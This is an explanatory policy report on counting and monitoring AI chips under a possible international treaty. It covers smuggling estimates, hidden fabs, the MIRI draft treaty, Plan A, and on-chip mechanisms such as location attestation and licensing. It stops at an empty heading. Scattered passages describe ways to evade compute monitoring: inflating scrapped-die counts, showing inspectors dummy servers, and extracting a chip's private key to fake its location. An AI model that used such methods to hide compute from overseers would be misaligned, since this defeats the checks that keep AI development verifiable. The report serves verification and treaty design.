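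Chip accounting can catch a violator 19 times in 20 only if the number of hidden chips is at least twice the uncertainty in the count. Detecting a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips that reliably would require an uncertainty of no more than 50,000, or 1.25 percent of the 4 million chips the producer has made.

### How well intelligence agencies could estimate Chinese output

Governments have spies and intercepted messages as well as public data. Some people who discuss these agreements think intelligence agencies could probably estimate the number of chips in another country to within 5 percent. They expect companies to keep ordinary records until late in the process, because nobody will have a reason to hide chips before then. During negotiations, each government would also want to prove how many chips it had.

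Critics point out that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by 50 percent, and they doubt that agencies will do better than independent researchers within the next few years. China and the United States might also distrust production records written by each other's chipmakers.

The public evidence favours the critics. The US Commerce Department's figure for Chinese output in 2025 was about a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch estimated. Officials may have kept a better estimate secret, but no public one comes close to being accurate within 5 percent. An agency could quickly improve on the public estimates if it obtained a fab's internal production data, but it might then be unable to show the evidence to other governments without exposing its source.

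Even if the optimists are right, an estimate accurate to 5 percent isn't precise enough to rule out a hidden cluster. For a producer of 1 million chips a year, the estimate could be off by 50,000 chips each year, and by a total of 100,000 to 200,000 after four years.

The deeper an agreement cuts, the more precise the accounting also needs to be. If each side may keep half its chips and one side hides another 5 percent of its original stock, it has 55 percent, or 1.1 times the limit. If each side may keep only 10 percent, hiding the same 5 percent gives it 15 percent, or 1.5 times the limit.

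### Smuggling

Smuggling changes where chips are but not the world total, because smuggled chips come from factories that keep good records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

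Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the flow at both the export end and the Chinese end. For the export end, it started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of such cases, which implies a true total of 1.25 to 10 times that number. For the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by their typical sales. After further adjustments, the median was about 530,000 for the export end and about 700,000 for the Chinese end.

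The estimates agree partly because they share methods. Epoch's dealer model draws on CNAS's, and an earlier estimate of 452,000 by the analyst Aqib Zakaria started from CNAS's number for 2024.

Adding Epoch's range to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that China acquired through official channels gives a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million, with a middle value of about 1.8 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore far exceeds 5 percent of China's stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of 2.8 million, but that includes capacity Chinese companies rent through the cloud. A treaty's accounts should list rented chips under the country where they are located, or inspectors will count them twice.

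A suspected smuggling case shows how the accounting balance works for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch. Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch puts the missing 50,000 at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the hidden cluster in the example above. The gap doesn't prove that Megaspeed sent the chips to China. Bloomberg's reporters could find the gap because they could compare imports with the count at the sites. A fab closed to inspectors would provide no comparable figure for the chips it supplied.

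### Retired chips and older chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips. That is reasonable for measuring world capacity, because sales have grown so fast that older chips make up little of the total. Ignoring retirements would be risky in a treaty, because an owner could report chips as scrapped and move them to a hidden site. If owners retired 5 percent of a stock of 32 million H100-equivalents each year, they would write off 1.6 million. Hiding one in 16 of those would be enough for a cluster of 100,000.

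The simplest rule is to count every chip as existing until an inspector has seen it destroyed. Owners who scrapped chips without an inspector present would then have to explain the missing chips, so companies would need warning before the rule took effect.

Chips made before an agreement are harder to account for. Epoch's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so they miss the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent. It would take almost 320,000 A100s to match 100,000 H100s, and Nvidia sold about 900,000 in 2022 and 2023 alone, according to Epoch's table. Many have probably changed hands since, and the original sales records wouldn't show the later owners.

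### What inspections would do to the error

To estimate a fab's output from outside, an analyst has to multiply several uncertain numbers:

H100-equivalents = wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip × share surviving packaging × H100-equivalents per chip

If the errors in these numbers are independent and fairly small, the combined percentage error is the square root of the sum of the squared individual percentage errors, as with the yearly errors above. The table starts with assumed errors that combine to about 25 percent without inspection. It then shows how the combined error changes as inspectors gain access to more records and reduce each error they can check to 1 percent.

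| Inspectors can check | Wafers | Good dies per wafer | Packaging losses | Chip performance | Error in yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Wafer starts | 1% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Wafer starts and die tests | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Wafer starts, die tests and packaging records | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Counting wafer starts, the blank wafers that enter the production line, removes little of the error on its own. Most of the improvement comes from following the product through to the finished package. With an error of 2 percent, the uncertainty after four years falls to between 40,000 and 80,000, close to the 50,000 at which inspectors could reliably detect a cluster of 100,000. Reading the serial number of every finished accelerator would be better, because inspectors wouldn't have to multiply estimates.

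These figures assume that the fab's records are accurate, but an operator could hide chips by overstating how many dies it scrapped. Making 1 million H100-equivalents a year takes about 2 million Ascend 950s, or 4 million dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is 80,000 wafers, before packaging losses. If the fab reported only 45 good dies per wafer, it could divert 400,000 dies a year while still reporting its wafer starts correctly. That is enough for 200,000 accelerators, or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

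HBM deliveries provide a separate check on this kind of fraud. If the 200,000 diverted accelerators each had 144 gigabytes of HBM, like the Ascend 950DT, they would need 29 million gigabytes in total. The memory maker's records would then show about 11 percent more HBM leaving its factory than the declared accelerators could use. Inspectors could detect this excess only if they knew the HBM total, ordinary packaging losses and stocks to within a few percent. The check would not cover accelerators with cheaper memory, such as the 950PR if Epoch is right about its design.

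A state that controls both factories could falsify both sets of records, but it would have to keep them consistent with each other and with what inspectors saw, which is harder than changing one number. Inspectors could also test a random sample of discarded dies to see whether they were faulty.

### Why past production is harder to count

An inspector at a production line can recount wafers if the first count looks wrong. For wafers made three years earlier, the only evidence left may be documents the company wrote when nobody was checking. The fab may have destroyed its faulty dies, and its customers may have resold their chips.

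Estimates of past chip production can change substantially, even for large American companies with audited accounts. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to Amazon's own disclosures. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent but the number of chips by only 5 percent, because Google had moved to newer models sooner than Epoch had assumed. For Huawei, Epoch has no revenue model and warns readers not to take its uncertainty ranges too literally.

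Scher and Thiergart recommend locating chips at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabs, and then keeping them under watch. The later this starts, the more of the stock has to be reconstructed after the fact. If inspectors entered the independent producer's factories after four years, they could limit later errors to about 20,000 a year, but the uncertainty of up to 1 million from the earlier years would remain.

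Inspectors could reduce some of this error by measuring a fab's real yield and revising earlier estimates. If analysts had assumed the wrong yield every year, one measurement would help correct all four estimates. Errors in the same direction add up faster than errors that partly cancel, but a single good measurement can remove more of them. The correction would be imperfect because a fab's yield usually improves over time, so the current figure would overstate its first-year output.

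Old errors would also matter less if production kept growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the first year's chips would provide only 4 percent of the computing power produced over four years. If a treaty slowed production, the uncounted older chips would remain a large part of the stock.

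### The balance in each case

To compare the three cases, suppose the agreement begins with 32 million H100-equivalents, and declarations and inspections leave 1.5 percent of them (480,000) uncertain, which is Plan A's estimate of the share the two governments would miss. Over the next four years, the coalition makes 40 million more under a production limit and loses track of 0.1 percent of those (40,000). In cases with an independent producer, that producer makes 4 million.

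| Case | Uncertainty in new chips | Uncertainty in all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production stays concentrated | 40,000 | 480,000 |
| Independent production, inspected | 60,000–90,000 | 480,000–490,000 |
| Independent production in known fabs closed to inspectors | 500,000–1 million | 690,000–1.1 million |
| Independent production in hidden fabs | 40,000 on paper | 480,000 on paper, with up to 4 million chips missing from the balance |

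If production stays concentrated, nearly all the uncertainty comes from chips made before the agreement. A coalition that monitored every new accelerator perfectly could still miss enough older chips for almost five clusters of 100,000. This case also assumes much better tracking than exists now. Epoch's median estimate is that about 3 percent of the world's stock has been smuggled. If the coalition lost track of 3 percent of 40 million new chips, the gap would be 1.2 million chips, which is larger than the gap the closed fabs cause in the worst case.

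An inspected second supply chain adds little to the total error. If its owner expelled the inspectors, the uncertainty would grow by up to 250,000 a year, though the inspectors' earlier measurements of yield and capacity would keep the first estimates after the expulsion fairly accurate.

Fabs closed to inspectors make only 9 percent of the new chips in this example but cause almost all the uncertainty in the total. Better records at TSMC or Nvidia couldn't compensate, because the largest error dominates when independent errors combine. The coalition would have to negotiate access, or assume when setting its limits that the producer had made as many chips as the estimates allow.

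Hidden fabs don't widen the calculated uncertainty, because their chips never enter the balance. Inspectors could discover these fabs only through evidence from outside the accounts, such as purchases of chipmaking equipment, unexplained electricity use or a report from someone who worked there.

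## Detection studies and treaty designs: monitoring fabs outside today's supply chain

To find an undeclared fab, outsiders would have to look for what it needs to run: a large building, electricity, water, gases, machines and trained people.

### What a fab looks like from outside

In 2018 TSMC announced that the first three phases of its Fab 18 in Tainan would make over 1 million wafers a year in more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom, the filtered space where machines process wafers. That is about 1.9 square metres per wafer of monthly capacity. At the same ratio, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month would need about 38,000 square metres, or more than five football pitches. A fab that uses multi-patterning instead of EUV needs more machines for the same output, so it would probably be larger.

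Fabs run day and night. If each wafer takes 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is an illustrative figure, the average load is

20,000 × 2,000 kWh ÷ 730 hours ≈ 55 MW

If each wafer takes 10 cubic metres of water, also an illustrative figure, the fab would use about 6,600 cubic metres a day before recycling. Much of this has to be ultrapure, so the site needs its own purification plant. It also needs special storage for toxic and flammable gases, and it uses so much nitrogen that suppliers often build a gas plant next door.

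A fab's machines and staff leave traces too. One EUV scanner arrives in about 40 freight containers. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ about 6,000 people. Grunewald and Phenicie list know-how and specialised staff among the main things a chip industry needs. A data centre needs far fewer people, and their skills are more common.

Researchers have studied the detection of data centres much more closely than that of fabs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines satellite images as an independent check, because public information about these sites is often incomplete. The most useful sign is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have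 them. In a test they cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. They report no comparable test for fabs.

Analysts would easily see a building the size of a commercial fab, but they might not know what it makes. Koopmanschap and Barten include fabs, along with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, among the sites that draw steady power. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady draw of 55 MW is therefore weak evidence of chipmaking. Water treatment and gas plants narrow the possibilities, but display factories and fabs for older chips also have them.

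Suppose a country has 500 large industrial sites and one of them is an undeclared fab. If a screening method flags 90 percent of such fabs and 5 percent of ordinary sites, it will flag about 25 ordinary sites, and any flagged site has less than a 4 percent chance of being the fab. Inspectors would need other evidence or the right to visit all the flagged sites.

### Whether a fab could stay hidden

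Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today. They expect this to change as the computing power needed to violate an agreement falls, because a violator could then use fewer or weaker chips from a smaller and simpler plant. Even then, they think the fab would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so inspectors would lose the ability to find data centres before they lost the ability to find fabs. They don't measure how small a working fab could be or how often analysts would find one.

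Whether a fab is harder to find than a data centre depends on that minimum size. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year as Ascend 950s takes about 8,000 wafers, or 670 a month. Scaled down in proportion from the larger fab above, a fab with that output would need less than 2 MW and about 1,300 square metres of cleanroom. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 MW. If fabs could shrink in proportion to their output, the fab would be much harder to find than the cluster.

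Fabs can't shrink that far, because every wafer has to pass through nearly every type of machine. Even a fab that makes a few hundred wafers a month needs a full set of machines, with air, water and gas systems to support them. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore probably right about low limits on training. About 860 Ascend 950s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need no more cooling than many ordinary commercial buildings, but the fab that made them would still be a substantial industrial site. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the data centre might well be easier to find than the fab.

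Fabs also give outsiders more time to find them, because they take years to build and then have to run for years. If outsiders had a 30 percent chance of discovering a hidden fab in any one year, the chance of finding it within five years would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

At 10 percent a year it would be only 41 percent. Neither rate comes from a measurement, and the difference between them matters a lot to a government deciding whether to trust an agreement.

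### When a country makes its own machines

Most of what outsiders know about the capacity of Chinese fabs comes from foreign toolmakers. If Chinese companies replaced those toolmakers, outsiders would lose some kinds of evidence, but not all.

| Evidence | Fab with imported machines | Fab with domestic machines |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner deliveries | ASML's and Nikon's sales records | Domestic toolmakers' records only |
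| Maintenance | Visits by foreign engineers, data on machine use | Domestic engineers only |
| Materials | Foreign suppliers' sales of resist and other chemicals | The same, until domestic suppliers replace them |
| Building, power and water | Satellite images, utility records | Unchanged |
| Staff | Recruitment, interviews, whistleblowers | Unchanged |
| Finished chips | Teardowns of products on sale | Unchanged |

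For fabs outside today's supply chain, monitors would lose the evidence most useful for estimating output, such as scanner sales records. These records give a scanner's model and speed, which limit how many wafers it can expose. A satellite image shows the building's size but not how many machines are inside or how well they work.

Materials would help for longer, since Chinese companies supply so little of the resist for immersion DUV. If each coating takes about 2 millilitres, a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month with 40 immersion exposures each would use

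20,000 × 40 × 2 ml = 1,600 litres a month

A Japanese supplier's photoresist sales could put a rough limit on Chinese output, though fabs also use the resist for older chips and can stockpile it.

Inspectors could make up for some of the lost records by counting Aishengna's immersion scanners and, for EUV, sets of mirrors. But they would need China's permission, which they don't need to see ASML's records in the Netherlands.

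Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six track chip production but only two include export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking the equipment as well as the chips, because controls on fabs will weaken as smaller plants become useful.

### What outsiders found out about Huawei's fabs

Huawei's fab network is the best available test of detection because Huawei had good reason to keep its links to the fabs quiet. The US Entity List restricted sales to Huawei, but many companies in its network weren't on the list.

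Outsiders found the network fairly quickly. Huawei bought almost no foreign chipmaking equipment in 2022, and Bloomberg reported on the network the next year. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues published a partial chart of how the companies are connected, based on tool purchases and ownership links, along with satellite images of their sites. One image shows Pengjin, a start-up that officially makes gallium nitride chips, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic chips. Pengjin could import nearly all the equipment that was off limits to PXW.

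Satellite images showed where the buildings were, but only company records linked them to Huawei. The estimate of Huawei's equipment spending depended on foreign suppliers' sales. If the machines had been Chinese, analysts could still have photographed the sites but would have had much less evidence of their owner, purpose or capacity. Even with the evidence they had, analysts were still unsure who owned some of the fabs in 2026.

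Other discoveries came later in the process. Analysts found SMIC's first known 7 nm-class chip only after it went on sale, and Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies before its purchases were discovered. The public learned of the Shenzhen EUV prototype only on 17 December 2025, many months after its completion, though governments may have known earlier. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) notes that the prototype's engineers had worked under fake names.

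A delay of nine months or more matters little for a prototype that makes no chips, but it matters more for a working fab. During a year's delay, a fab producing 2,000 wafers a month with 50 good dies per wafer could make enough dies for 600,000 Ascend 950s, or 300,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate ignores packaging losses and assumes the fab could get the memory.

These cases can't show how often outsiders miss a fab, because the list includes only fabs they found. They suggest that identifying a large fab's owner and estimating its output are harder than finding the building. Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because nobody can control how a machine is used once it enters the country. For chip accounting, this means inspectors who visit only the fabs China describes as advanced could miss production elsewhere.

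### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The most detailed rules for chip factories are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. A technical body would monitor the factories under an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The table applies the main provisions of Article VI to two situations.

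| Provision | China is a party with its own supply chain | A producer stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor chips from fabrication to installation, including HBM, testing and packaging | Covers SMIC, CXMT and the packaging firms, if China declares every site | Doesn't apply |
| Halt production that inspectors can't track | Makes a closed fab a violation, but China has to shut it | Doesn't apply |
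| Approve each transfer of equipment for making AI chips | Covers a Chinese scanner sold to a Chinese fab | Stops legal imports but not domestic machines |
| Limit yearly AI chip production, if the Council chooses | Needs accurate counts at Chinese fabs | Doesn't apply |

The draft controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Parties can normally buy chips from one another, but a transfer of equipment needs the Council's consensus, even within one country. MIRI reasons that chips are useful for a few years, while a fab can produce them for many. Without this rule, a state might join the agreement, build a supply chain and then withdraw.

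If China were a party, this rule would close much of the gap left by ASML's missing records, because Aishengna couldn't legally deliver a scanner for AI chip production without American consent. China could equally block ASML's deliveries to TSMC. Article VIII also restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication, which would probably cover the Shenzhen EUV project. China would have to accept its current disadvantage in manufacturing, although TSMC would have to stop advancing too.

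The draft leaves important definitions to annexes. MIRI suggests recognising AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM, but Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. US export controls illustrate the risk of a narrow definition. Patel and colleagues report that in 2023 a new method of calculating feature size took CXMT's memory out of the restricted category, although its manufacturing process hadn't changed.

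MIRI points to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, and the dies for 1,000 Ascend 950s come from about 40 wafers weighing roughly 5 kilograms in total. Checks at a fab's gate would therefore reveal little, so inspectors would have to count wafers, dies and packages inside, using cameras and spot checks. A closer precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors many kinds of nuclear equipment and materials and publishes guidelines for building plants that are easy to inspect.

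Article VI relies on denying supplies to producers outside the agreement. Members normally couldn't sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. A state that joined could make and own chips without facing a protective response from the others. The draft's wider enforcement plan includes sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting a dangerous AI project. Denying supplies would work well against a state that needs ASML's machines but would do little to one that makes its own. MIRI acknowledges that China has an emerging domestic supply chain but still considers it "quite feasible" to monitor existing production.

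### Plan A and other proposals

Plan A would put Chinese production under inspection from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories and their customers would have to register and submit to inspections. Both governments would tell factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors would check that new chips went to monitored data centres.

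If China is a party and declares all its fabs, this design covers an independent Chinese supply chain as well as TSMC's. Analysts have long struggled to establish who owns some of China's fabs, so Astral Codex Ten is too optimistic about China when it calls control over new chips "easy" because only a few factories can make them. Plan A would slow AI development rather than stop it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, and it assumes computing capacity will grow. Inspectors would therefore have to keep up with new fabs, whereas MIRI's Council could cap production.

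According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, it would eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. Adding other countries later is reasonable while no third state can make accelerators alone, but controls on machines would work only if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperated from the start.

A Chinese withdrawal would be much harder to handle. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a deterrent in which the two sides threaten to destroy data centres if either abandons the agreement. It argues that they would have to destroy the fabs as well, which makes the threat harder to carry out. A state that kept its fabs could eventually replace the lost chips. Each side would also need to know where the other's fabs are, so undeclared production would weaken enforcement as well as accounting.

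Two broader reports from 2025 offer less specific rules for fabs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes both fab inspections and production tracking, while the report by Baker and colleagues includes production tracking but not fab inspections. Both designs could cover a Chinese supply chain if China were a party, but tracking without inspections would rely more on Chinese companies' own records. Baker and colleagues' approach would therefore work better for TSMC than for a fab whose records other governments distrust.

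If a producer stayed outside the agreement, verifiers would have to rely on the methods both reports describe for finding hidden computing, which include satellites, whistleblowers and human intelligence. Harack and colleagues add monitoring power use, and Baker and colleagues add intercepted communications and cyber intelligence. These methods might find a fab or the data centres that use its chips, but they couldn't measure its output nearly as accurately as inspectors inside the fab could.

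### Whether inspections would expose secrets

A government that intends to comply might still refuse inspections, because inspectors could learn things that help a rival. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the access needed to check compliance often exposes military or commercial secrets. The paper is about monitoring the computing used to train AI, but its argument applies at least as well to fabs.

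Daley compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise and serve one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant that houses it is full of unrelated trade secrets. A fab is large and stays in one place, like a silo, but like a fermenter it may make products for different uses, with phone processors, accelerators and military chips coming off the same machines.

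The records that would help inspectors most, such as die tests, are also among the most sensitive. Die tests reveal yields, and the positions of failed dies on the wafer can help a rival learn about weaknesses in the process. Delivery records could reveal military customers. Chinese officials would also worry that a list of fabs and their imported parts would help Washington choose its next export controls.

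Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules with US controls on addictive medicines, which also require factories to register and accept inspections but haven't created a surveillance state. This is a fair reply to worries about civil liberties, but it doesn't answer the secrecy objection, because American officials inspect American drug factories, whereas Plan A would send American auditors into SMIC and Chinese auditors into American chip factories. A closer example, also from Astral Codex Ten, is a January 2026 US rule that requires an outside laboratory to confirm that certain chips don't exceed their reported performance. The laboratory can test a finished chip without learning how the fab made it.

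Daley's main proposal, which he calls filterability, is that inspectors should receive only the information they need and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. At a fab, a jointly built counter could report the number of wafers and good dies without revealing their designs or defect maps. Inspectors could also concentrate on finished packages and serial numbers, which reveal little about the manufacturing process. But seeing less of the earlier stages would make them less able to notice dies that leave before packaging.

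MIRI's draft allows a similar compromise for sensitive data centres, which could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. A treaty could extend this to fabs that make military chips. Daley cautions that nobody has shown filtering can work against a determined state. An analyst can also learn more from totals by combining them with other data. For example, monthly counts of good dies and wafer starts would give a fab's average yield, even if inspectors never saw any test results.

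Better technology doesn't necessarily make agreement easier, because a system that detects more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

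To keep such disputes from restarting in each negotiation, Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they settle their positions. They would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test for, and a trusted panel would publish its conclusions and error ranges but keep sensitive methods secret. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. For chips, the two governments could start with one 28 nm fab in each country, because the processes there are less valuable, and measure how accurately inspectors can count wafers, dies and packages.

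## Engineering proposals: on-chip governance when some accelerators are made outside the coalition

Inspectors who can't follow a chip from the fab to a data centre might be able to check it once it is running. Several proposals would use an accelerator's hardware or firmware to report or limit where it is and what it does. These on-chip governance mechanisms could fill some gaps in chip accounting, but only for chips whose makers install them.

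### Location attestation

An accelerator with this mechanism holds a private key, a secret number that its maker stores in it at the factory. Checking the chip's location takes four steps:

1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the maker's records to confirm which chip answered.
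4. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The greatest possible distance d depends on the round-trip time t and the signal's speed v:

d = v × t ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after the query puts the chip within 400 km. Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks an accelerator that should be in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass as one in Malaysia. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the higher speed and accept a wider circle. The time the chip takes to sign widens it further, by about 500 km for every 5 milliseconds.

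AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS wouldn't work as well because smugglers can fake the signals and because the signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre.

The delay method has worked in tests. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested 11 false data-centre locations against measured delays. The delays ruled out nine and were consistent with the true site. One of the 169 probes that responded gave an impossible result because its registered position was wrong, so a verifier would have to check the probes' positions too.

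The main weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could answer the landmark from a nearby computer while the chip was somewhere else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that the operators of a large smuggled data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

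A chip that is switched off or in a warehouse can't respond to a check, so someone has to find out why it didn't respond. But inspectors can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends testing whether the equipment runs.

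### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells chips that can sign such replies, and its Fleet Intelligence software can report their location. The software began as an optional tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a small program that sends data on power, temperature, use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and Nvidia compares them with reference values to verify that the GPU is genuine and unaltered. This signed check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

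On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, about half a percent of the 20.7 million accelerators in Epoch AI's sales table from January. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement. A smuggler wouldn't install the software, so Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report data with the chips it has sold.

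The US Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them. Foster said they never put this in writing.

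Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. The package also includes the MATCH Act, which would now let ASML service restricted scanners with US permission instead of banning the work.

The Chip Security Act's location requirements have weakened. A 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The June 2026 text from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, also accepts periodic audits or written assurances from a trusted company. It can't force companies to change their hardware for location checks, and it doesn't apply to chips in the United States. It allows the Commerce Department to keep a register of exported chips and their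 users but doesn't require it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the register should be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty. She also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after the law passes.

Under one clause, the department may waive the requirements if both they unduly burden American companies and other export powers haven't dealt with enough foreign chips outside the rules. A growing Chinese supply could therefore help end tracking on American chips as well.

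### Offline licensing

With location attestation alone, a smuggled chip keeps working after officials locate it, but licensing would make it stop. The licensing authority signs a file that names one chip and allows it a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations, and slows down or stops when it reaches the limit. A counter that only goes up prevents the owner from using the same file twice. The system can work offline because the owner can carry the file to the data centre on a memory stick.

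Licences would have to be short to prevent a banned training run. At 30 percent of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations estimated for GPT-4 in

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30) ≈ 670,000 seconds

or less than eight days. With 90-day licences, a state could seize the chips the day after renewal and finish several such runs before they stopped.

Licensing is still a proposal. In 2025 Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting without the right licence, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes as much harder than locating them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting.

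### Usage reporting and flexible guarantees

Chips could also keep signed records of their work, including the number of operations performed and fingerprints of the program and model in memory. Inspectors would add up the records and look for missing time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records cover 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 are enough for about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, just below the strictest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

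Fleet Intelligence reports how busy a GPU is, but this doesn't reveal whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. Baker and colleagues think on-chip records could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method. They also list unsolved problems, including how to confirm which code ran when the owner tries to disguise it.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a separate secure processor beside the accelerator. This processor could save copies of the accelerator's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the accelerator connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. The guarantees are flexible because the processor can enforce different rules without new hardware.

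In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network devices and tamper-proof server enclosures as unfinished work. Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 list of methods that could be ready in about a year includes delay-based location checks, but not FlexHEGs or on-chip licensing. Location attestation is therefore the only one of these mechanisms close to wide use, and it restricts the chip least.

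### How coverage grows

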